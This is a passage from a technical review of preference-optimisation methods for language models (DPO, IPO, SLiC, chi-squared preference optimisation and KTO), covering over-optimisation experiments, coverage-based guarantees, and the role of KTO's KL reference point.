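Tang and colleagues tested this on summarisation, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge quality. They relabelled a human-feedback dataset with this judge and trained much smaller policies on the result. (They give the policies' size as 110 million parameters, but elsewhere give 700 million for models of the same class.) They tried the six losses described above with values of β from 0.01 to 100. They trained each policy for 20,000 steps and evaluated it every 2,000, using the judge to compare its summaries for 256 training prompts with those of a fixed policy trained online against the same judge.

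For every loss, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar divergences, but at different values of β. IPO's squared loss and the truncated quadratic loss did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. For DPO's logistic loss, Tang and colleagues also report that a β of about 1 gave the best results over training as a whole, so DPO has no sharply defined best β. At β = 0.01, DPO soon reached large divergences and poor quality. At β = 100, it stayed so close to the reference model that it had difficulty reaching the peak.

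The loss and β therefore mainly determined how far a run moved along a shared curve of summary quality against KL divergence. IPO's stronger regularisation did not produce better summaries at a given divergence. The judge had also labelled the training data, so a difference in preferences between raters and judge cannot explain the decline.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC at three model sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with human labels and larger models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. Each run made one pass through the data, with four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the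 dataset.

With all three losses, weakening the regularisation improved the win rate up to a point and then lowered it. Most weakly regularised runs peaked after a quarter of the data, then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. No run saw any pair twice, so repeated training on the same labels cannot explain the decline. The smallest model reached the highest divergences and began to decline almost at once.

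IPO reduced the decline but did not generally prevent it. At the same β, it kept the divergence lower than DPO and SLiC did, and its win rates fell less. IPO showed little or no decline only with the largest model. That exception does not necessarily conflict with the shared curve that Tang and colleagues found. Because IPO regularises more strongly at the same β, the largest model may not have reached the divergence at which quality falls.

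Rafailov and colleagues also fitted a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for RLHF:

win rate ≈ d · ( a − b log d ), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, and the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d. The data therefore support this particular formula less strongly than the general finding that the curve rises and then falls.

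The decline did not show in the usual training statistics. Within each model size, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had no clear relationship with the win rate. The training loss did not predict the win rate well either. Correcting DPO for its tendency to favour long responses changed the relationship between divergence and quality, but did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

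The relationship between win rate and the log ratio of the preferred response was more complicated. Win rates rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, then fell as their probability dropped further. This fits the evidence above that likelihood displacement can be benign.

Rafailov and colleagues studied where the probability goes in a problem small enough that they could list every outcome. A recurrent neural network chose among three actions at each step of a short tree. They first trained it to imitate three action sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single comparison between two of them. At each β tested (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5), all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. Repeated DPO runs reached different solutions, as expected from a loss with many minima.

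### Coverage and reward errors

These experiments leave open whether over-optimisation is unavoidable. The dataset may lack the information needed to prevent it, or the training methods may be using that information badly. Huang and colleagues argue for the second explanation and blame the KL penalty. Their argument depends on a measure of coverage:

C(π) = E[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

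They assume that the reference model produced the dataset's responses, so the ratio compares how often the policy writes a response with how often raters would have seen it. C is 1 for the reference model. If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference model gives that response 1 per cent of the time, C is 100.

C limits the effect of errors in the learned reward. Suppose the reward's mean squared error is ε² on responses from the reference model. Weighting each response by π/π_ref converts an average over the reference model's responses into an average over the policy's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's responses is therefore at most √C · ε.

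KL divergence gives no comparable limit. Suppose a policy puts 10 per cent of its probability on a response that the reference model produces once in a million attempts, and scales down the probability of every other response by the same factor. The KL divergence is only about 1.1 nats, far below what Song and colleagues measured for DPO, but C is about 10,000. If the learned reward is too high by 1 for that response and correct for all others, the mean squared error on the reference model's responses is one in a million, which would be almost impossible to detect. The error on the policy's own responses is 0.1, the limit that C gives.

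Theorists distinguish two kinds of guarantee by whose coverage determines how much data is needed. Under a single-policy guarantee, the trained policy comes close to any chosen competitor with an amount of data that depends on that competitor's C. Under an all-policy guarantee, the amount depends on the largest C among all the policies the model could represent. For a language model, this largest C is enormous, because those policies include one that always writes the same string of random tokens. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that DPO's data requirement scales with all-policy coverage.

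Single-policy guarantees usually come from pessimism, which means judging each policy by the least favourable reward consistent with the data. A pessimistic method avoids unrated responses unless there is evidence that they are good.

### How far each penalty lets a probability rise

The RLHF optimum multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the response's reward and Z is the normalising constant. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, the best response has reward R but is very rare under the reference model, and almost all other responses have a reward of 0. Z is then close to 1, so the optimum multiplies the best response's probability by nearly exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000.

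Huang and colleagues add a second penalty, β times the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This divergence is the average of ½(z − 1)² over responses from the reference model, where z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It equals (C − 1)/2, so penalising it also penalises C.

On the same average, the KL divergence is the mean of z log z. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, so the reward minus β times the slope of the combined penalty must be the same for every response. The slope of ½(z − 1)² + z log z is z + log z, which gives

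r(x, y) = β · ( z + log z ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

This equation limits z. The average of z over the reference model's responses is 1, so at least one response has z of 1 or less, and its z + log z is also at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so z + log z is at most 1 + R/β for any other response. If z is above 1, log z is positive, so z must be below 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for KL alone. Halving β squares the KL limit, to about 485 million, but raises the new limit only to 21.

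### From DPO to χPO

The new equation can replace the one behind DPO. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels between two responses, just as β log Z(x) did, and the Bradley–Terry likelihood then gives the loss for χ² preference optimisation (χPO):

L(π) = −E[ log σ( clip( βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) ) ) ], where φ(z) = z + log z.

Here z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, and the clip limits the difference to the range [−2R, 2R]. With φ(z) = log z and no clip, this is the DPO loss. χPO therefore requires changing little more than one line of DPO code and, like DPO, generates no text during training.

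The derivation works only if the KL term stays. The slope of the χ² penalty is finite at z = 0, so with that penalty alone the optimum could give a low-reward response zero probability, and the equation linking its reward to its ratio would then fail. Any positive weight on the KL term keeps every probability positive, because the term's slope contains a logarithm that falls without limit as z approaches zero.

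Unlike DPO's loss, χPO's loss changes when both responses in a pair become less likely by the same factor. In the three-response example above, DPO's loss at β = 1 is 0.47 for both policies A and B. χPO's loss is 0.32 for A and 0.47 for B, so χPO favours A, which kept the rated responses likely.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues compare the trained policy with any competitor in terms of true average reward, with no penalty subtracted. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that with high probability the trained policy falls short of the competitor by at most

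√(C/n) + βC + 1/(βn),

where C is the competitor's own coverage coefficient. The second term is the cost of holding the policy back, and the third is the cost of trusting a flawed reward. Setting β in proportion to 1/√(Cn) balances them and makes the whole bound proportional to √(C/n). Four times as much data then halves the possible shortfall.

The proof works because the χ² penalty offsets the reward error. Errors can inflate the trained policy's apparent reward by up to √C · ε, where C now measures that policy's own coverage. The penalty subtracts an amount proportional to βC, and the difference √C · ε − βC never exceeds ε²/(4β), however far the policy has moved. A KL penalty cannot offset the error in this way, because it may be close to 1 nat when C is 10,000.

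The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, that both responses in each pair are sampled independently from the reference model, and that the model can represent the optimum of the combined objective. The omitted constants include e^(2R), which is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. The best β depends on the competitor's C, which developers do not know. Choosing β without knowing C gives a weaker bound, proportional to C/√n.

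The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the implicit rewards βφ(z) of any two responses to a prompt, including responses outside the dataset, differ by no more than some limit. The bound worsens as this limit grows. Policy B's implicit rewards differ by 8.5 at β = 1, whereas a limit of 2 would be enough for rewards between 0 and 1. The assumption therefore excludes some of the policies that cause problems for DPO. The clip acts only on pairs in the dataset, so it does not enforce this assumption. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking every pair of responses may be impractical. They also analyse a version with an explicit reward model, which avoids the assumption but needs reinforcement learning.

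No method can achieve the guarantee without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues show this by constructing two sets of preferences for which no algorithm can always find a nearly unbeatable policy, however much data it has, even though the data cover such a policy well. For general preferences, they offer an iterative version of χPO that requires broader coverage.

### An example with four responses

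Huang and colleagues show the difference between the penalties with an example that has one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. The reference model gives the first response, a safe one, a probability of 1/2. The second and third are rare, with probability 1/(2n) each, and the fourth has the remaining probability. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one of the two rare responses has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. The model only has to learn which rare response has the reward of 1.

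With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14 per cent chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both hypotheses then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. No method could reliably find the best response, but a good method should still perform as well as a policy that always gives the safe one, for which C is only 2. The table applies the closed forms for n = 1,000 when the learner has picked the wrong hypothesis.

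| β | Bad rare response, DPO (%) | Average true reward, DPO | Bad rare response, χPO (%) | Average true reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.00 | 2.4 | 0.49 |

At β = 0.05, DPO gives the bad response almost every time. The probability of the safe response falls from 50 to 4 per cent, even though that response had the highest reward of any in the data. χPO misestimates the reward in the same way, but its smaller multiplier keeps the bad response rare.

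A well-chosen β does prevent DPO's failure in this version. At β = 1/log n, which is 0.145 here, DPO does slightly better than χPO at the same β, and its shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√n. To make DPO fail at every β, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which one response is better than the rest by only about 0.05 for n = 1,000. At β = 0.145, DPO gives that response only 59 per cent of the time. DPO needs a much smaller β to choose it reliably, but that brings back the failure on the first prompt.

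With both prompts, they prove that DPO falls short by at least 1/16 if β is at most 1/(2 log n), and by at least about 0.04/log n if β is larger. The second bound is only 0.006 for 1,000 comparisons, but it shrinks slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million halves it, whereas χPO's bound falls by a factor of about 32. This is a worst-case result, since the rewards on the second prompt change with n and the learner always breaks the tie the wrong way. It shows that no setting of β can give DPO the same general guarantee as χPO, but not that a well-tuned DPO run will usually do badly.

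### Why a likelihood term is not enough

DPO also fails on this example when a supervised fine-tuning term is added. In the version that Huang and colleagues analyse, the term rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference model's responses. The reference model gives the two rare responses equal probability, so the term has the same value whichever of them the policy favours. The term does not push the policy towards the right hypothesis or discourage it from choosing between the two hypotheses.

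Earlier proofs had suggested that such a term makes DPO pessimistic. A fully pessimistic method evaluates each policy under the reward least favourable to it, then picks the policy that does best. In the example it would choose the safe response, which earns 0.5 under both hypotheses. DPO with the added term reverses the order. It first finds the reward under which the best possible result is lowest, then adopts the best policy for that reward.

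The two orders give the same answer if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that any average of two possible rewards is also possible. Averaging the two hypotheses would give both rare responses a reward of 0.5, so the policy would have no reason to favour either over the safe one. The set of rewards that a neural network can represent need not be convex, and the proofs do not apply when it isn't.

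### χPO on summarisation

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summarisation data with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table shows the win rate at the end of training, with the standard error over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
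| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the most common setting for DPO, one pass at β = 0.05, the two methods perform about the same. χPO does better with longer training or weaker regularisation, where DPO's performance collapses. At β = 0.05, χPO also lost more than 8 points by the fourth pass, so it reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. In this test, a developer who can tune β and stop early would gain little from χPO, but one who cannot would be much safer using it.

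The experiments also don't test the theory cleanly. The ratio z can be enormous for a long response, which made training unstable. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced φ with z^α + γ log z, limited the size of the first term, and searched over α and γ for each setting. DPO had no such extra parameters to tune. Their list of settings suggests that only the runs with two passes at β = 0.05 used the full χ² term (α = 1), while the others used α = ¼, a penalty between KL and χ² in strength. They state that their proof extends to such penalties with a slower rate.

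At the same β, χPO's KL divergence was much lower than DPO's. A comparison at equal divergence would show more directly whether χPO performs better for a given divergence or only stays closer to the reference model. χPO may also have less over-optimisation to correct in larger models, since in the scaling study by Rafailov and colleagues, over-optimisation was worst at 1 billion parameters.

### Faster rates for KL-regularised learning

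Other theoretical work is more favourable to the KL penalty. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study a setting in which random flips of the preference labels protect the raters' privacy. They prove that the shortfall shrinks as 1/n under single-policy coverage, and that no method can do better in general. Removing the flips gives the ordinary case. According to their survey of earlier results, theorists proved a rate of 1/√n under single-policy coverage in 2023, 1/n under all-policy coverage in 2024, and 1/n under single-policy coverage in 2025.

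The KL penalty's 1/n bound shrinks faster than χPO's 1/√n bound (with 10,000 comparisons, 1/n is 0.0001 and 1/√n is 0.01), but the two bounds apply to different quantities. Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward, while Wu and colleagues bound the shortfall in the regularised objective, which is reward minus β times the KL divergence. Wu and colleagues attribute their faster rate to the curvature that the penalty gives this objective, and note that earlier work on private labels reached only 1/√n when it measured reward alone.

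The regularised bound can be converted into one on true reward. If the trained policy is within δ of the best possible value of the regularised objective, a competitor's true reward can exceed its own by at most

δ + β · KL( competitor ‖ π_ref ).

The bound on δ is proportional to 1/(βn). Reducing β shrinks the second term but raises the first. The best choice is β proportional to 1/√n, which makes the total fall as 1/√n, so the advantage over χPO's rate disappears.

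These results also need the data to cover the KL optimum itself, whereas χPO's guarantee holds for any competitor that the data cover. A small β can push the KL optimum towards rare responses. In the four-response example, the true KL optimum at β = 0.05 gives the good rare response 96 per cent of the time. Its C is about 1,800 and there are 1,000 comparisons, so the bound is useless there. The faster rates therefore do not contradict the failure that Huang and colleagues describe.

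*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the forward KL divergence, using numerical scores for single responses instead of preferences. Its method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(βδ) to come within δ of the best value of the regularised objective. The paper also proves that the rate returns to the slower 1/δ² when regularisation is weak, and reports the same for the reverse KL. This matches the conversion above, since a small shortfall in true reward requires a small β.

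Their closed form also shows that the forward penalty is a poor defence against rare responses. In the notation used here, the optimum is

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / ( λ − r(x, y) ),

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives that response about 90 per cent of the probability, however rare it was under the reference model. If its high reward is an error, a forward penalty of this strength does almost nothing to contain it.

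The right measure of success depends on the purpose of the penalty. In Ziegler and colleagues' writing-style experiments, the penalty was part of the task definition, so the regularised objective was a fair description of the goal. If the penalty only guards against errors in the learned reward, the right measure is true reward, and Huang and colleagues' bounds are more relevant.

Neither of the faster results applies to DPO as developers use it. Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both subtract an explicit allowance for uncertainty from the estimated reward before computing the policy, and DPO does not. The allowance is largest for responses that the data cover poorly, so in the four-response example it would cancel much of the spurious reward of a response that no rater had seen. Huang and colleagues argue that such allowances cannot be computed faithfully for a large language model.

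## How KTO uses KL divergence as a reference point

KTO is the only one of the three methods whose loss function contains a KL divergence, written z0. KTO uses z0 as a baseline rather than a penalty. It subtracts z0 from the log ratio of each rated response, which counts as a gain if the result is positive and a loss if it is negative. KTO needs this baseline because it trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, whereas DPO uses the rejected response in each pair as its baseline.

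### Gains and losses in prospect theory

The idea of a baseline comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose between uncertain outcomes that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992. In this theory, people judge an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z0, such as their present wealth. The value they attach to it is typically

(z − z0)^α for a gain, and −λ(z0 − z)^α for a loss.

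In experiments with monetary gambles, the median person had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Because α is below 1, sensitivity diminishes with distance from the reference point. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, and a second $100 adds only 48.4. Because λ is above 1, people are loss-averse, and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. The median person would therefore refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, although the gamble gains $25 on average.

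Prospect theory also describes how people distort probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues left this part out of KTO because people do not see a language model's full distribution over responses.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues use prospect theory to define a family of training objectives, which they call human-aware losses (HALOs). The outcome is the response's log ratio, possibly multiplied by a constant. The reference point is the average outcome over a chosen distribution of responses. A loss is a HALO if it is a weighted sum of values, plus a constant, and each value never falls as the outcome rises relative to the reference point.

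DPO fits this definition, with the rejected response as the reference point and log σ as the value function. IPO does not fit in the same way, because its loss rises again once the margin passes the target. That rise keeps IPO's margins finite, but the definition excludes it, so whether a loss fits the definition is a weak indication of how well it restrains a policy.

The evidence that being a HALO helps is limited. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two HALOs, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two other losses on models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The HALOs did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Four methods are also too few to separate the effect of being a HALO from the effects of their many other differences.

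In that comparison, the offline version of PPO matched DPO on all but the largest model, even though it simply used a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. This result led to KTO because it suggested that labelling each response as good or bad might be enough.

### The loss term by term

Let a be the log ratio of the rated response, log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The KTO loss for one example is

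λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(a − z0) ) ] if the response is desirable,

λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z0 − a) ) ] if it is undesirable,

where z0 = KL( π ‖ π_ref ) for the prompt. Training minimises the average over the dataset.

Suppose β = 0.1, z0 = 4 nats and the response's log ratio is 10 nats. The response is 6 nats above the reference point, and σ(0.1 × 6) is 0.65. With both weights at 1, the loss is 0.35 if raters marked the response desirable and 0.65 if they marked it undesirable.

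KTO replaces the power function of prospect theory with the logistic function, because the power function made optimisation numerically unstable. The logistic function flattens far above and far below the reference point, so it keeps diminishing sensitivity in both directions. β sets how quickly it flattens. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe β as a degree of risk aversion and introduce it directly, whereas DPO's β comes from the coefficient of the KL penalty in RLHF. They report that the two have a similar practical effect on drift.

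KTO replaces prospect theory's loss-aversion coefficient λ with two weights, λ_D and λ_U. In prospect theory, λ applies to any outcome below the reference point. In KTO, the rater's label determines which weight applies, so a desirable response keeps the weight λ_D even when its log ratio is below z0.

KTO's recommended weights do not imitate human loss aversion, in which losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. The weights on desirable and undesirable examples, λ_D and λ_U, are both 1 by default. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise making the total weight on desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They suggest favouring undesirable examples only for tasks such as preventing toxic output. When they weighted undesirable examples twice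 as heavily on balanced data, the score on one reasoning benchmark fell from 52.6 to 30.5.

### What the reference point represents at the RLHF optimum

Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the KL divergence as the reference point because they assumed that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. The average log ratio of π to π_ref over the policy's own responses is, by definition, KL(π ‖ π_ref).

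The following calculation gives this choice a second interpretation. At the optimum of the KL-penalised RLHF objective, the log ratio of a response with reward r(y) is

a(y) = r(y)/β − log Z.

Averaging both sides over responses from the optimal policy gives the KL divergence:

z0 = E[ r ]/β − log Z.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes log Z:

a(y) − z0 = ( r(y) − E[ r ] ) / β.

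KTO's score β(a − z0) is then the response's reward minus the policy's mean reward, so a response counts as a gain if its reward is above that mean. DPO uses the second response in each pair to remove the intractable partition function, while KTO uses the KL divergence to remove it for a single response.

In the earlier example with two responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the log ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and the KL divergence is 0.11. Subtracting the KL divergence from each log ratio gives 0.27 and −0.73, which are the two rewards minus the mean reward of 0.73.

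The calculation shows what z0 would mean at the RLHF optimum, but not that minimising the KTO loss leads to that optimum. It also requires the exact KL divergence, which KTO does not compute.

### Estimating z0 from mismatched pairs

An unbiased estimate of z0 would need fresh responses from the policy at every step, which offline methods avoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues reuse responses already in the batch. They take a small group of m examples, pair each prompt with the next example's response, and pair the last prompt with the first response. The estimate is the average log ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative:

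ẑ0 = max( 0, (1/m) · Σ log( π(y_j|x_i) / π_ref(y_j|x_i) ) ), where y_j is the response that follows y_i.

All m examples share this value. The estimate costs an extra forward pass, and no gradient flows through it.

KTO estimates the KL divergence by averaging log ratios over mismatched prompts and responses, because the matched responses are often deliberately good or bad examples with unusually large log ratios. But a mismatched prompt about cooking might be paired with an answer about tax law, which the policy would almost never write in reply. The average then measures how training has changed the probability of irrelevant text, and it can be much higher or lower than the KL divergence.

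Taking the maximum with zero adds an upward bias. If the average log ratios in two groups are 2 and −2 nats, the estimates are 2 and 0, so their mean is 1 instead of 0. The estimate can also be too low, because the policy may learn to make undesirable responses less likely after any prompt, which lowers the log ratios of the mismatched pairs. If training moves probability to text outside the dataset, every log ratio in the batch could be negative, and the estimate would be zero however large the true divergence was.

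Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO's estimate of the reference point is biased, but argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, because people give too much weight to responses they have recently judged. This may be true, but it gives no reason to expect the two biases to match.

Smaller groups make the estimate noisier. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* guide requires more than one example per device and recommends at least four per step. It warns that a larger effective batch does not help if each step uses only a few examples, because the software estimates z0 separately at each step.

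Ethayarajh and colleagues set z0, the KL estimate, to zero when supervised fine-tuning has already used the desirable responses and the resulting model serves as the reference. In this common situation, they expect the estimate to approach zero quickly because the policy has already learned what is desirable, so it mostly spreads out the probability it takes from undesirable responses. Setting z0 to zero avoids the extra computation. They say that the estimate is necessary if there was no supervised fine-tuning, or if the fine-tuning used data outside the KTO dataset.

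Setting z0 = 0 removes the KL divergence from the loss. The log ratio still compares each response's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model, which is now the only baseline.

### What the gradient does with z0

Since no gradient passes through z0, the gradient for a desirable example is

−λ_D · β · w · ∇log π(y|x), where w = σ( β(a − z0) ) · σ( −β(a − z0) ).

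For an undesirable example, the sign is positive and λ_U replaces λ_D. Training therefore always raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. The reference point affects only the weight w, which is largest when a equals z0.

The table compares this weight with DPO's at β = 0.1. The first column is a desirable response's distance above z0 for KTO and the margin for DPO.

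| Distance or margin (nats) | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −30 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| −10 | 0.197 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 30 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO treat well-learned examples almost identically, but DPO concentrates on badly learned examples while KTO largely ignores them. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as protection against noise, since a desirable response with a very low log ratio may be mislabelled. They also warn that KTO can ignore examples that are difficult but correct, and suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting.

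In KTO, a larger z0 can push the policy further from the reference model, whereas a KL penalty would pull it back as the divergence grew. Suppose a desirable response has a log ratio of 30 nats at β = 0.1. With z0 = 0, its gradient weight is 0.045. If z0 rises to 20 nats, the response is only 10 nats above the reference point and its weight rises to 0.197, so training pushes its probability up more than four times as hard.

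For an undesirable response with a log ratio of −10 nats, the same rise in z0 reduces the weight from 0.197 to 0.045. A higher KL estimate therefore shifts weight from undesirable responses that have already become less likely to desirable ones that have already become more likely. This can raise or lower the overall divergence, depending on the data.

KTO restrains the policy through the flattening of the logistic function. Once a response's log ratio is far from z0, the updates from that response become small. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that z0 "exists purely to control the loss saturation".

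### Blunt increases in reward

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* offers an intuition for how the KL term affects what the model learns. On this account, if the model raises the log ratio of a desirable response in a blunt way, the KL divergence rises too and the model makes no progress, so it must learn what specifically makes the response desirable.

If a and z0 both rise by 5 nats, the value of the loss stays the same. But the optimiser follows the gradient, which is computed with z0 held constant.

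A prompt with two possible responses shows the difference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* derives a closed form for this case in its analysis of binary classifiers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) assumes that the reference model gives each outcome a probability of one half. If p is the policy's probability for the desirable response, then

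a − z0 = (1 − p) · log( p/(1 − p) ).

This expression rises from zero at p = 0.5 to a maximum of 0.28 at p = 0.78, then falls back towards zero as p approaches 1, because beyond 0.78 the KL divergence grows faster than the log ratio. If the dataset contained only the desirable rating, the loss would be lowest at p = 0.78, and an optimiser that differentiated z0 would stop there. KTO does not differentiate z0, so its gradient keeps pushing p upwards even though the loss rises.

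Even if KTO passed the gradient through z0, z0 would not act as a reliable penalty on KL divergence. Desirable examples would tend to lower the divergence, but undesirable examples would tend to raise it, because their loss falls when z0 rises. With balanced data and equal weights, the two effects would largely cancel.

The weights do little to discourage blunt changes either. Suppose that at β = 0.1 a desirable response's log ratio is 5 nats. If the change is specific to the right prompt and z0 is zero, the weight is 0.235. If the change is blunt and z0 is also 5, the weight is 0.25, so the blunt change gets a slightly stronger push in the same direction.

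The undesirable examples better explain how KTO learns to distinguish desirable from undesirable responses. A change that makes all responses more likely also raises the probability of the undesirable ones, and the gradients from those examples counteract it. Training therefore favours changes that separate the two groups. Without undesirable examples, the gradient is a reweighted version of the supervised fine-tuning gradient. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained KTO only on desirable responses, it averaged 29.6 across six benchmarks at β = 0.01 and 31.1 at β = 0.1, compared with 29.7 for supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

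However, the mismatched estimate is reasonably good at detecting bluntness, because the mismatched log ratios rise when the policy makes a response more likely regardless of the prompt. The estimate fits the intuition behind the reference point better than it fits the definition of KL divergence, but it still affects training only by changing the weight on each example.

### One-sided ratings have no stopping point

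IPO gives every pair a finite target even when all raters agree, but KTO does not. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive KTO's gradient for a prompt with two possible responses, y_a and y_b, in a proof about contradictory ratings. Setting the share of raters who favour y_a to 1 gives the unanimous case, in which y_a is always desirable and y_b always undesirable.

Let δ be the policy's log-odds of y_a over y_b. With both weights equal to λ, the gradient becomes

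dL/dδ = −βλ · [ π(y_b) · w_a + π(y_a) · w_b ],

where w_a and w_b are the weights w for the two responses. Every factor in the brackets is positive while both responses have some probability. The gradient is therefore negative at every finite δ, and the loss has no interior stationary point. Training keeps raising the odds of y_a until the probability of y_b approaches zero.

The table shows this process at β = 0.1, using the exact KL divergence and a reference model that assigns equal probability to each response. The last column gives the gradient's size relative to its starting value.

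| Probability of y_a | z0 (nats) | y_a's log ratio minus z0 | y_b's log ratio minus z0 | Gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.99 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.05 | −4.55 | 95 |
| 0.9999 | 0.69 | 0.001 | −9.21 | 81 |

In the last row, the KL divergence has almost reached its maximum for this prompt, yet the training signal still has 81 per cent of its original strength. IPO with the same β would stop raising the probability at 0.993 and reverse any further increase.

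For β below 1 and λ = 1, the log-odds eventually grow as (1/β) · log(β²t) under gradient descent with very small steps. Xu and colleagues found the same growth for DPO's margin, so β again changes only how fast the log-odds grow. In practice, KTO depends on early stopping and on parameters shared across prompts, as DPO does.

### What changes when parts of the loss are removed

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested each part of the loss by training Zephyr-β-SFT, a chat model derived from Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult tasks.

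| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Full KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point (z0 = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| No reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| Concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Risk-neutral value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Removing z0 lowers scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, though most of the improvement on GSM8K remains. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 falls only from 12.5 to 12.1 per cent, and general knowledge and coding scores barely change.

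Even the four-point difference on GSM8K is uncertain. Every GSM8K score in the comparison is a multiple of 0.5, which would be consistent with a test of 200 questions. In that case, four points would be eight questions, and each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. This model was fine-tuned on a different dataset, UltraChat, so the result is at least consistent with the advice to estimate z0 in such cases.

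The shape of the value function matters more. The concave version uses log σ, as DPO does, so it gives large weights to desirable responses to which the policy still assigns low probability. The drops of 11.0 and 9.4 points suggest that ignoring such examples helped on this dataset, perhaps because some labels were wrong.

The risk-neutral version of KTO replaces the logistic function with the identity, which gives every example the same constant weight. Because no gradient flows through z0, the reference point then has no effect on training. Nothing slows the fall in an undesirable response's probability, however small it becomes. This version's performance collapses on BBH, which is strong evidence that the logistic function's saturation, more than the KL term, keeps a KTO policy usable.

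The version of KTO without a reference model saves memory by assuming that the reference distribution is uniform. The score becomes log π(y|x) plus the policy's entropy, which is the response's log-probability relative to the policy's average. (The paper prints a minus sign before the entropy, which does not follow from the definition of KL divergence.) This version also set the weight λ_D to 1.75, so the comparison with standard KTO changes two things at once. Ethayarajh and colleagues found it more sensitive to the weights than standard KTO.

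### Other choices of reference point

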